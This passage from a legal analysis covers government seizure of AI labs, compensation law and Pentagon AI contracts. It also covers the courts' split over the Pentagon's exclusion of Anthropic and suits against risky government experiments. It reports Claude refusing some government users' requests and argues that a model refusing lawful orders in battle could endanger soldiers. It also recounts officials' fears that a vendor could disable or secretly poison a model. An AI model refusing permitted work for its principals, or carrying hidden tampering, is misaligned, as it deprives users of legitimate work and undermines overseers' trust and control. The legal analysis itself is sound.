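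If Congress had said nothing relevant, the seizure would fall into the second category, and the government would look for a history of Congress accepting such actions. That approach worked in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), where the Supreme Court let the President suspend Americans' claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the embassy hostages. Congress had long tolerated such settlements. The government could also cite President Roosevelt's seizure of a strike-bound aircraft plant in California in June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war. Jackson had defended that seizure as Attorney General, and in 1952 he had to explain why the steel mills were different.

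A seizure today without a new statute would probably fall in Jackson's third category, because Congress let the requisition power expire and kept a narrower, conditional one. The government would reply that letting a power lapse is not the same as forbidding it, and that the Congress of 1953 had no view about AI. The reply is fair, but Jackson did not require an express ban, so the owner has the better argument. A President might have a somewhat stronger case if the lab's model were already controlling weapons in a war, since taking it over would then look more like commanding the armed forces.

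Winning in court would restore less to an AI company than it did to the steel companies. Unlike a steel mill, model weights can be copied, and officials could have put copies on a classified network before the ruling. A judge could order officials to delete the copies, but would have to rely on the government's word that they had done so.

### Recent rulings on emergency statutes

The government would prefer to base a takeover on an existing statute, but two recent Supreme Court decisions make it riskier to read old emergency laws broadly. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court rejected a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt under a law that let the Education Secretary "waive or modify" loan rules in an emergency. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Court held that a 1977 statute letting the President "regulate" imports in an emergency did not let him impose tariffs.

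Rozenshtein connects the tariff ruling to the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize any executive power of vast economic or political importance. Chief Justice Roberts invoked the doctrine, but only two justices joined that part of his opinion. The other three in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. An AI lab could make either argument against an order to retrain a model or hand over its weights.

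The government has two good replies. First, Congress plainly meant the Defense Production Act to let presidents direct private companies, so some compulsion is part of its purpose. Second, Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine to national security. But he dissented in the tariff case, and the majority did not accept that the subject put the President's reading of the law beyond challenge.

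Because several leading labs have foreign investors, government lawyers might also try the 1977 statute itself, which covers property in which a foreigner has an interest. It lets the President freeze such property, but he can confiscate it only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States, and only from foreigners who took part in them.

### Why a lawful seizure usually ends in money

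An owner cannot use the right to just compensation to stop a lawful taking if he can sue for the money afterward. The Tucker Act gives him six years to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, where a judge decides the case without a jury.

The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which a pesticide maker tried to stop a federal agency from using and disclosing its secret test data. The Court treated trade secrets as property that the government can take. A lab's secret weights very probably qualify too. But Monsanto could claim compensation only for data it had submitted while a statute promised confidentiality. After Congress changed the law, the company knew the agency might use or disclose its data and submitted it anyway. A lab that gives the government a model for testing should therefore want a firm promise of secrecy first.

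In 1952 the government argued that the steel companies should wait and sue for money. The justices were not satisfied, partly because earlier cases had cast doubt on whether an owner could recover anything for an unlawful seizure. The appeals court that hears these claims has since held that the government may owe compensation even if officials broke the law, as long as they were acting within their general duties.

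The former owner still has to decide whether to sue first for the return of the company, in a district court, or for money, because he cannot pursue both at once. If he sues for the company first and loses, he may have used up much of the six years he has to sue for money.

The owner of a seized AI company would have no trouble showing that the government took something. In 1943 President Roosevelt seized coal mines to prevent a strike, and officials had the American flag raised over them and put up signs that read "United States Property!" One company, Pewee Coal, sued over the five and a half months of government control. The government replied that it had barely interfered. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court held, five to four, that this was a real taking. The company recovered about $2,200, the part of its losses that came from wage payments the government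 had approved.

An owner who keeps possession of his property has a much weaker claim, even if an order stops his business completely. During the same war, officials closed most of the country's gold mines to free miners and equipment for more useful metals. The mine owners got nothing in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), because the government had never occupied or used the mines. A lab that had to stop a training run, or to switch off a model as Anthropic did in June 2026, would face that precedent. Modern courts sometimes award compensation for a regulation that goes too far, but owners seldom win.

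The lab's customers would have no better claim to compensation. In 1918 the government requisitioned a steel maker's entire output for the year, and a company called Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government had taken only the steel, so it owed Omnia nothing for the contract. A hospital chain that relied on a seized model would probably lose for the same reason.

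### What a model is worth

Courts normally award market value, meaning what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller. This measures what the owner lost, which can be far less than what the government gained.

A judge valuing seized frontier weights would have very few sales to compare. The cost of training is easy to document but is a poor measure of value, since an expensive model may fail while a cheaper one succeeds. Investors price whole labs, including the staff and the models the lab may build next. If most of the researchers resign after a seizure, the government could argue that it never acquired much of what the investors were paying for, and the owner would answer that the seizure caused the resignations.

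The former owner of an AI lab could cite *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years during the Second World War, and the company lost its customers because it had no other plant to serve them from. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the government had to pay for the lost customer base as well as rent for the building. Ordinarily the government pays only for the premises, because the business can move. The lab's former owner cannot move the business either if the government has taken the weights, the computers and the right to use the research.

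*United States v. Cors* (1949) would help the government. During World War II, the government requisitioned a steam tug after its own demand had pushed up the price of tugs. The Court held that the owner could not collect the part of the price that came from the government's special need. An AI lab's value might include a large premium of that kind, and separating it from the value created by civilian demand would require much guesswork.

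If officials copy the weights and leave the lab with its own set, the lab can keep selling access, so it might have lost only the fee the government should have paid. But if the copy leaks, competitors can use the model for free, and the loss could be most of the company's value. The valuation date also matters more than it does for land, because a newer model can overtake a leading one within months.

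A judge can find that the government acted illegally and still award nothing. In the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve lent the insurer AIG $85 billion and demanded almost 80 percent of its shares. A large shareholder, Starr International, sued. In 2015 a trial judge agreed that the Federal Reserve had no authority to take the shares, but he set damages at zero because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court later held that the claim belonged to AIG, not Starr. An AI lab's investors could lose in the same way if the government takes shares in exchange for a rescue and the lab's new management decides not to sue.

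### Limits that the government accepts by contract

An owner who keeps his company may try to limit by contract how the government uses its AI, but the Pentagon has been resisting such limits. Rozenshtein reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days.

OpenAI published parts of its agreement with the Pentagon in late February and early March 2026. The agreement allows use for all lawful purposes, but says the Pentagon will not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, or let it direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI said the agreement refers to the laws and policies in force at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. That would be valuable if a court agreed. But because the surveillance limit includes the word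 "intentionally", the parties could dispute whether it covers Americans' messages that officials collect while watching foreigners. Much of the rest repeats existing legal duties.

A company has a reasonable chance of discovering a breach by the government if the model runs on the company's own servers, and much less if it runs on a classified network. If it finds one, it has to decide whether to stop work. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that standard defense contracts require a contractor to keep working while a dispute is pending. Commercial contracts seldom do this. The usual defense clause covers claims that arise under a term of the contract. A company might argue that a serious breach by the government falls outside that clause, but the Pentagon can insert a broader version. Many AI deals also use agreements to which the standard procurement rules do not automatically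 apply, so whether a company can stop work depends on the terms it negotiated.

While Google was working on Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage project, more than 3,000 employees asked it to cancel the contract. Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel, and stopping would have damaged its record, which agencies consult before awarding new work. Google finished the contract and did not seek another for the project.

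If a suit over a contract's ban on surveillance has to go to the Court of Federal Claims, the company can seldom get an order making the government keep its promise. It can ask for damages, but an AI lab's financial loss is hard to measure when the Pentagon uses its model to watch other people. The real harm is to the people being watched, who did not sign the contract. They could claim that the ban was there for their benefit, but courts usually require clear evidence that the parties meant to benefit the person suing, and a limit protecting all Americans is probably too general.

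Government contracts also normally let the government terminate for convenience, which means ending the work because it no longer wants it. It then pays for completed work and reasonable closing costs, but not for the contractor's expected future profits. A contractor can challenge the termination by proving bad faith, which is very difficult. A lab that insists on enforcing a limit therefore risks losing the contract, although termination would end the government's right to use a model it was only renting.

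A different problem would arise if Congress passed a statute letting the Pentagon monitor Americans with AI, and the Pentagon did so despite its promise to the lab. Government lawyers would invoke the sovereign acts doctrine, under which the government is not liable as a contractor for general measures it takes as a lawmaker. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a buyer of surplus government silk lost money because the federal railroad authority had stopped carrying silk by freight. He recovered nothing because the embargo was a general measure and was not aimed at his contract.

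The lab has a good reply in *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). In the 1980s regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favorable accounting treatment. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989, and some of the banks collapsed. The Supreme Court held, seven to two, that the government owed them damages. According to the main opinion, the government had promised to bear the cost if the rules changed. It could change the rules and still keep that promise, so the banks were not asking to be exempt from the new law.

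A lab that wants the same protection should write into the contract that the limit still applies if the law changes, and that the government will pay a stated sum if it breaks the limit. Courts do not readily find that the government has given up its power to legislate. They can, however, enforce a promise to pay, although the surveillance would still go ahead.

A lab may protect its limits on use better by keeping control of the model than by any contract clause. If it runs the model itself, it can monitor how people use it and build in refusals. In its August 2025 guide on AI intellectual property, which Trope analyzes, the Pentagon tells its buyers to seek rights to modify and upgrade AI systems, in some cases without the original developer. It has practical reasons for this, since the Army and the Air Force have had trouble maintaining weapons when they lacked the technical data. But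 if a lab sells both the weights and the right to modify them, the government is free to remove the refusals itself and would not need the DPA to do so.

### Who may challenge an intelligence agency's purchase

The bid protest is the one kind of contract case in which the Court of Federal Claims can readily issue an injunction. A company complains that an agency broke the rules when buying something, and the judge can stop the award. *Percipient.ai v. United States* decided who may bring a bid protest.

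The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had hired the contractor CACI for a large project that included software for recognizing objects. Percipient sold a program that it thought could do that part of the job, but it had not bid because it could not supply the whole project. A federal statute requires agencies, and through them their contractors, to use commercial products where practicable instead of paying for new ones. Percipient sued, alleging that the agency had never properly considered its program.

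In 2024 two of three appeals judges let the suit continue. They reasoned that Percipient was not challenging the award to CACI, so it did not need to have competed for it. The full Federal Circuit disagreed in August 2025 and upheld the dismissal for lack of standing in a split decision, Bloomberg Law's *Percipient.ai’s Software Protest Blocked by Full Fed. Cir* (2025) reports. Under the ruling, only an actual or prospective bidder whose own economic interest depends on the award counts as an "interested party", whatever violation it alleges.

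The majority's rule is clear and prevents potential subcontractors from holding up a defense project, but the dissent has the better argument about enforcement. A company that bids for the whole project has no reason to complain that the agency ignored someone else's software, and may prefer to be paid for writing its own. If the supplier of that software cannot sue, it is hard to see who would enforce the preference for commercial products.

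After *Percipient*, a lab that loses a bid to build an intelligence agency's model can still protest, but the judge must consider national security before stopping the award. A specialist firm whose safety-testing tool the winning lab refused to use probably cannot protest. Neither can the resident or the watched woman, because they have nothing to sell.

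## Two courts on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

Anthropic was selling to the Pentagon until the two disagreed about what the military could do with Claude. Officials then excluded the company, and it sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the officials had illegally punished Anthropic for speaking out. A month later an appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that the Pentagon could lawfully exclude it.

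### From contract talks to a ban

By the summer of 2025, the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. It had also awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's looser terms for the military allowed even offensive cyber operations, but never mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

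That fall the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

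Both sides also argued their case in the press. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's term. Hegseth warned that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

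Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline passed, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to make the designation and that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

The paperwork came afterward. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on Tuesday. The Pentagon notified Anthropic on Wednesday. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

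Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers, and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company because they were worried about being associated with it.

### Why there were two cases

The Pentagon relied on two statutes. According to Lawfare, Congress passed the first in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malware into classified military networks. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The statutes look similar, but their differences affected the outcome.

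| | 2011 statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 statute (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct it covers | sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Notice to the supplier | none required in advance | required in advance, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
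| Less intrusive measures | the Secretary must find that none are reasonably available | the agency head must find the same |
| Where a supplier can sue | an ordinary federal trial court | only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Anthropic therefore filed two cases on March 9. In San Francisco, it challenged the two social media orders and the designation under the 2011 statute. It also petitioned the D.C. Circuit to review the exclusion under the 2018 statute, because no other court may do so.

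The 2011 statute also bars court review, but only when the government limits disclosure of its determination. Lawfare argued that the wording might protect only the decision to withhold information, leaving courts free to review the designation. The bar did not stop Lin from reviewing it, and the government filed its whole administrative record on her public docket. A Secretary who kept his reasons secret would have a better argument that no judge could review them.

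### The evidence about sabotage

Michael's assessment was the government's entire explanation for the designation. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its red lines. In his view, the Pentagon would then be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief scientist and its head of public sector work, and the government produced nothing to contradict them. Once Anthropic has delivered a model for a military system, it cannot alter the model, shut it off or see what users ask it. The model does not change by itself either. Anthropic can replace it only by training a new one, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

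The government's explanation then shifted. On March 17 Michael swore that Anthropic might well alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later he filed another declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were telling Lin that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would secretly poison a future version. But the Pentagon decides whether to install it, and offered no evidence that its tests would miss such tampering.

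Lin also looked at how officials had behaved. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the model, and Michael had kept negotiating with the company after calling it an unacceptable threat. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. The government did not explain why it would want to do these things if it suspected Anthropic of sabotage.

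That left two incidents. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Later an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to a military software supplier, questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Neither incident involved anything hidden, so both are poor evidence of a plan to sabotage.

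### The California judgment

Lin had temporarily blocked all three measures on March 26. On August 27 she found no real dispute about the important facts, so she ruled without a trial, siding with Anthropic on almost every claim.

**Retaliation.** A plaintiff claiming that officials punished it for speech must show that the Constitution protected the speech, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The officials can still win by proving that they would have done the same thing anyway. Much of Lin's evidence of motive came from the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

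The government replied that it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin disagreed, noting that the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years and that nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. Courts give the government more leeway when it acts as a customer, but she held that forbidding other companies to deal with Anthropic went far beyond choosing a supplier. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the test more lenient to the government. At the hearing she had asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the President, and its lawyer would not give a yes or no answer.

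**Due process.** Lin relied heavily on *Hesai v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The appeals court held that Hesai was entitled to a fair procedure because the label both hurt its reputation and disqualified it from some government contracts. Unless the government shows a particular need for speed, it must warn the company first, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company answer in writing.

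Anthropic had received no such warning, and it saw Michael's assessment only after it sued. Lin thought a warning could have made a real difference, because the assessment rested on a mistake about the technology that Anthropic could easily have corrected.

Government lawyers conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin read the 2011 statute used for the designation as aimed at covert attacks, so it did not cover a company openly insisting on a contract term. She reasoned that the statute would hardly limit the Secretary if he could treat a supplier as an adversary for being stubborn or asking awkward questions.

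The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one, and his letters to Congress omitted the required discussion of alternatives. Pentagon rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it. The government called these errors harmless. Lin replied that better information might have changed Hegseth's mind or led Congress to object.

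**Arbitrary action.** Lin also found the designation arbitrary, because the Pentagon's explanation was implausible and appeared to be a pretext. She inferred that officials had written the assessment to justify a decision Hegseth had already announced. Michael finished the assessment one business day after the announcement. Lin compared the case with the contrived explanation for the census question that the Supreme Court rejected in 2019.

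**Orders by other agencies.** The APA bars agencies from imposing sanctions or issuing orders that the law does not authorize. Lin held that nine agencies, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the Energy Department, had broken this rule by cutting Anthropic off. Five others, including NASA, won on this claim because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

Anthropic lost its ultra vires claim against the President's order. The claim failed under *Dalton* because Anthropic had mentioned several procurement statutes without bringing a claim that he violated any of them. The loss did little harm to Anthropic's case, since it could still challenge what the agencies had done to carry out the order.

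The President was not a defendant, so Lin directed relief at the agencies, as the courts had done with the Commerce Secretary in the steel seizure case. She set aside the designation and Hegseth's order and granted a permanent injunction. But she did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon could still lawfully end its contracts.

### The D.C. Circuit's two rulings

On April 8, all three D.C. Circuit judges hearing the case in Washington refused Anthropic's first request, which was to suspend the exclusion while the case went on, although they accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Metz, 2026, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single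 private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains vital AI during a conflict. But they agreed to hear the case quickly.

Anthropic also asked the Pentagon to reconsider, and received the Pentagon's decision in early June. The company then had a second petition before the court, apparently challenging that decision, and the judges combined the two cases. On September 25 they denied both petitions 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

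The 2018 statute covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to manipulate how it functions, so Katsas did not need to find that Anthropic was planning sabotage. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude to prevent behavior the company does not want. Those restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once, and the disagreement over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what it needed. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk the statute covers.

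This conclusion depends on reading "manipulate" to include a supplier's open control over its product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, while Congress's statements point to a different kind of threat. The words "any person" give the majority's reading some support, since they do not require an enemy. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts, and judges often read a general phrase after such a list as covering only similar things. On the majority's reading, nearly every AI lab manipulates its product, because nearly all of them train their models to refuse some requests. The main remaining limit would be the requirement that exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure be reasonably available.

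The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. On retaliation, it held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. On due process, it found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given the company a fair chance to object.

*Hesai* normally requires a warning beforehand, so a chance to object afterward should be enough only if the matter was urgent. The Pentagon's plan to keep using Claude for up to six months is hard to reconcile with that urgency. The government can reply that removing Claude overnight during a conflict would also have been dangerous. It also had a better argument in Washington than in California that any lapse was harmless, because the Pentagon had by then considered Anthropic's objections and kept the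 exclusion in place.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Clearinghouse's summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she disagreed over the definition of a supply chain risk and thought Anthropic met it. The second point is probably a mistake, since that view would have supported the majority.

### The government's best argument

The Pentagon's supporters make a stronger case than Michael did in March. Thayer (2026), whose think tank supports the administration, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the government cannot end judicial review by mentioning national security. Thayer complains that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses of it.

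This argument holds even if Anthropic has no secret backdoor, because its influence over Claude comes from training, which is over before the Pentagon receives the model. Katsas quoted Amodei's description of training that gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Testers can try thousands of situations and still miss the one that comes up in a battle, and a model that refuses an order at that moment could get soldiers killed. A commander might reasonably not want to depend on even an honest company if it has said it disapproves of some lawful orders. Ending its own contract would not fully protect the Pentagon, because other contractors had built Claude into the products they sell it.

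The argument is a good reason to stop buying Claude for weapons and military planning. It is a weaker reason to call Anthropic a security risk, because the company had offered to help with the switch away from Claude and, as Lin pointed out, ordinary procurement rules seem able to deal with subcontractors. It does not justify banning Claude from the Treasury or forbidding a defense contractor to use it for unrelated commercial work.

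### Why the courts disagreed

The two courts differed partly because they were reviewing different things. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott that the government's own lawyers would not defend. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a decision about what the Pentagon and its contractors could put into Pentagon systems, which looks much more like a customer's choice.

The wording of the statutes explains some of the remaining difference between the two courts. If Katsas and Rao had been applying the 2011 statute, they would have had to call Anthropic a possible "adversary" that might "subvert" a system, and they might well have found that too far-fetched.

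But the difference between the statutes cannot explain why the constitutional rulings differed, because the same First Amendment applies in both courts. Lin probably would not have upheld the exclusion under the 2018 statute either, because she had found the Pentagon's explanation implausible and pretextual, which makes a decision arbitrary under either law. The judges drew opposite conclusions from the same incidents. Lin treated the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a customer service problem that Anthropic had helped to solve, while the majority in Washington treated refusals of that kind as proof that Claude might not perform. Much of the disagreement came from how far each court deferred to the government. The majority thought that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's job. Lin was also willing to defer, but only to a concern that the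 government had explained and that its officials seemed to hold.

Each court has a fair point about motive. Hegseth made his threat conditional on the contract term and presumably would have dropped it if Amodei had given in. That is good evidence for the majority's view that the refusal caused the exclusion. But the officials announced the punishment publicly before doing any analysis, and when they explained it, they kept returning to what Anthropic had said. The Pentagon probably wanted a different supplier because Anthropic refused the term, and the publicity led it to go much further than replacing the company.

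Politics may have played a part. President Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and President Biden appointed Lin. But Henderson, who dissented, is also a Republican appointee, and she had joined the order against Anthropic in April.

### Where the cases stand

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he had skipped the notice Congress required. The CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, similarly complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer tell what counts as a risk.

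The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction, but the conflict with Lin's judgment gives the judges another reason to take this one.

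The government appealed Lin's March injunction in April, and the Ninth Circuit put that appeal on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Public reports do not make clear whether the government has also appealed the August judgment. It normally has 60 days from the entry of judgment to do so.

For now, both rulings apply. Under the 2018 statute, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors do for it. Other agencies may buy Claude, and defense contractors may use it in the rest of their business.

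### What the four plaintiffs could take from these cases

Anthropic avoided most of the obstacles that would stop others from suing over a government AI project. The orders named it and were costing it money, so it had standing. Congress had waived immunity for both suits. The President and the Defense Secretary had used social media to announce the ban, and the government had filed its reasons on the public docket. If the Pentagon had classified Michael's assessment and the details of how it uses Claude, Lin would have had much less to check Michael's claims against.

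The former owner of a seized lab could also claim retaliation if officials took his company because he had criticized them. The claim would help him even if a statute allowed the seizure, since officials may not use a lawful power to punish speech. He would need evidence of their motive, though, which would be harder to get if they had not posted it online. The government would cite the D.C. Circuit and reply that it acted because he refused a term it needed. He would also be asking a judge to make the government give up a model it is using, which is more than Anthropic won, since Lin left the Pentagon free to switch to other suppliers.

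Two facts that came out in California might help the injured man. The Pentagon tests each version of Claude before using it, so there should be records of the results. A deployed model also stays the same, so if a judge ever got him access to the version that hurt him, an expert could give it the same inputs again.

Suing Anthropic would not tell the woman under surveillance whether anyone had used Claude to watch her, because the company cannot see what the military asks Claude to do. Surveillance of Americans was half of the original dispute, but neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI for it. The cases would help the resident even less, because nobody in either one asked a judge to stop the government from building or running a model.

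## Whether a court would halt a government experiment feared to be catastrophic

The resident wants a judge to stop a training run before anything goes wrong. The most similar past suits came from people who feared that an accident in a government physics experiment or space launch could kill millions of people, or everyone. Those suits failed, mostly because judges considered whether officials had followed the right procedure, not whether the danger was acceptable.

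### Colliders and space probes

In 1999 Walter Wagner sued the Energy Department over Brookhaven National Laboratory's particle collider, which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. He feared that it might create a strangelet, a speck of hypothetical matter that could convert everything it touched and eventually reduce the Earth to a dense ball about 100 meters across. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson 2016) reports that Wagner simply asked for an injunction because of the risk of death. The government claimed sovereign immunity, but the court never ruled on that defense. Wagner sued again in New York in 2000 under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before starting them. The judge dismissed that case on procedural grounds connected with the earlier suit.

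In 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Besides strangelets, they feared a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth and a runaway reaction started by a magnetic monopole, another hypothetical particle. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the suit because the American role was too small to be a "major Federal action" under NEPA. The United States had paid $531 million, less than 10 percent of the construction cost, and had no vote in CERN, the European organization that runs the collider. Judge Helen Gillmor acknowledged that the scientific debate was extremely complex, but she held that Congress had not passed NEPA to let people conduct that debate in federal court.

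The appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three Ninth Circuit judges held that Wagner lacked standing because his fear was speculative and no order against the US government would stop a machine that CERN controlled. If the Energy Department ran the AI project itself, it could not argue that someone else controlled it. The ruling on speculative fear would still help the department, although the opinion is not binding precedent.

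The lawsuits over space probes concerned plutonium-238, which supplies electricity on missions too far from the sun for solar panels and causes cancer if inhaled. In 1964 an American satellite carrying 2.2 pounds of it burned up in a failed launch and spread it around the world. NASA launched the Cassini probe toward Saturn in 1997 with 72 pounds on board, and the probe was due to swing back past the Earth at a distance of about 500 miles. NASA put the chance of the probe hitting the atmosphere at less than one in a million. It predicted about 5,000 extra cancer deaths if that happened, while one critic, a retired professor of radiological physics, suggested 40 million.

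Opponents of NASA's Cassini flight sued in Hawaii under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The judge found that NASA had carefully studied the possible accidents and health risks, and held that he could not second-guess its expertise. As Johnson points out, whether the flight was unreasonably dangerous made no difference to the ruling. Cassini passed the Earth safely in 1999. Similar suits had failed to stop the Galileo probe in 1989 and the Ulysses probe in 1990.

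### When an agency judges its own experiment

Johnson, a law professor, objects that the agencies running the collider and the probes also decided whether the projects were safe enough, and he found embarrassing mistakes in how they did it. He doesn't argue that the projects were too dangerous.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review the strangelet danger. According to the judge and writer Richard Posner, each of them either planned to take part in the experiments or wanted the results for his own work. They reasoned that cosmic rays had been striking the moon in much the same way for billions of years without destroying it. They wrote that one of their calculations left "a comfortable margin of error". Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, worked out that this calculation showed only that the chance of destroying the Earth was at most one in 10,000. The true risk could be zero,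 but US regulators often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. After Kent complained, the four recalculated the upper limit as one in 100,000 and removed the word "comfortable".

A European team made a simpler mistake. It calculated that the yearly chance of disaster was at most one in 500 million, and concluded that the collider was safe to run for 500 million years. At that maximum yearly risk, the chance of disaster over the whole period would be about 63 percent.

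NASA's risk estimate for Cassini had a similar problem. NASA put the chance that a software error would send the probe into Earth's atmosphere at three in a trillion. Weeks after Cassini flew past Earth, NASA lost a different spacecraft at Mars because some of its software used English units instead of metric ones.

Johnson blames incentives as well as carelessness. A project's staff get all the career benefits if it goes ahead but bear only a tiny share of the risk to the public. Agencies also protect their programs, and employees learn not to cause delays. In 1957 the head of physics at Brookhaven wrote that the laboratory should deny its accelerator to anyone whose "emotional build-up" might harm cooperation, however good a physicist he was. People also tend to neglect small chances of disasters that have never happened, and experts are often overconfident. Johnson doubts that politicians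 will correct these errors, because the harm may appear long after they leave office.

Johnson's stories of famous physicists who wrongly dismissed nuclear fission are weak evidence, because anyone looking back can find experts who were wrong. The errors in the collider reports are better evidence, because the reports were written to reassure the public about exactly this danger and other physicists could check the arithmetic.

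Johnson finds the APA the most promising of the legal routes he considers. He argues that a willing judge could use it to review a dangerous experiment as arbitrary, though the statute mainly concerns agencies that regulate other people. He thinks the FTCA is useless for this purpose because it provides only money after the harm and shields policy choices from suit. NEPA requires an agency to study a danger but not to avoid it. Congress could amend the APA or the FTCA to guarantee review of catastrophic and irreversible risks, but Johnson would rather have judges make that review possible by narrowing doctrines they created. He does not discuss standing, the ground on which Wagner finally lost.

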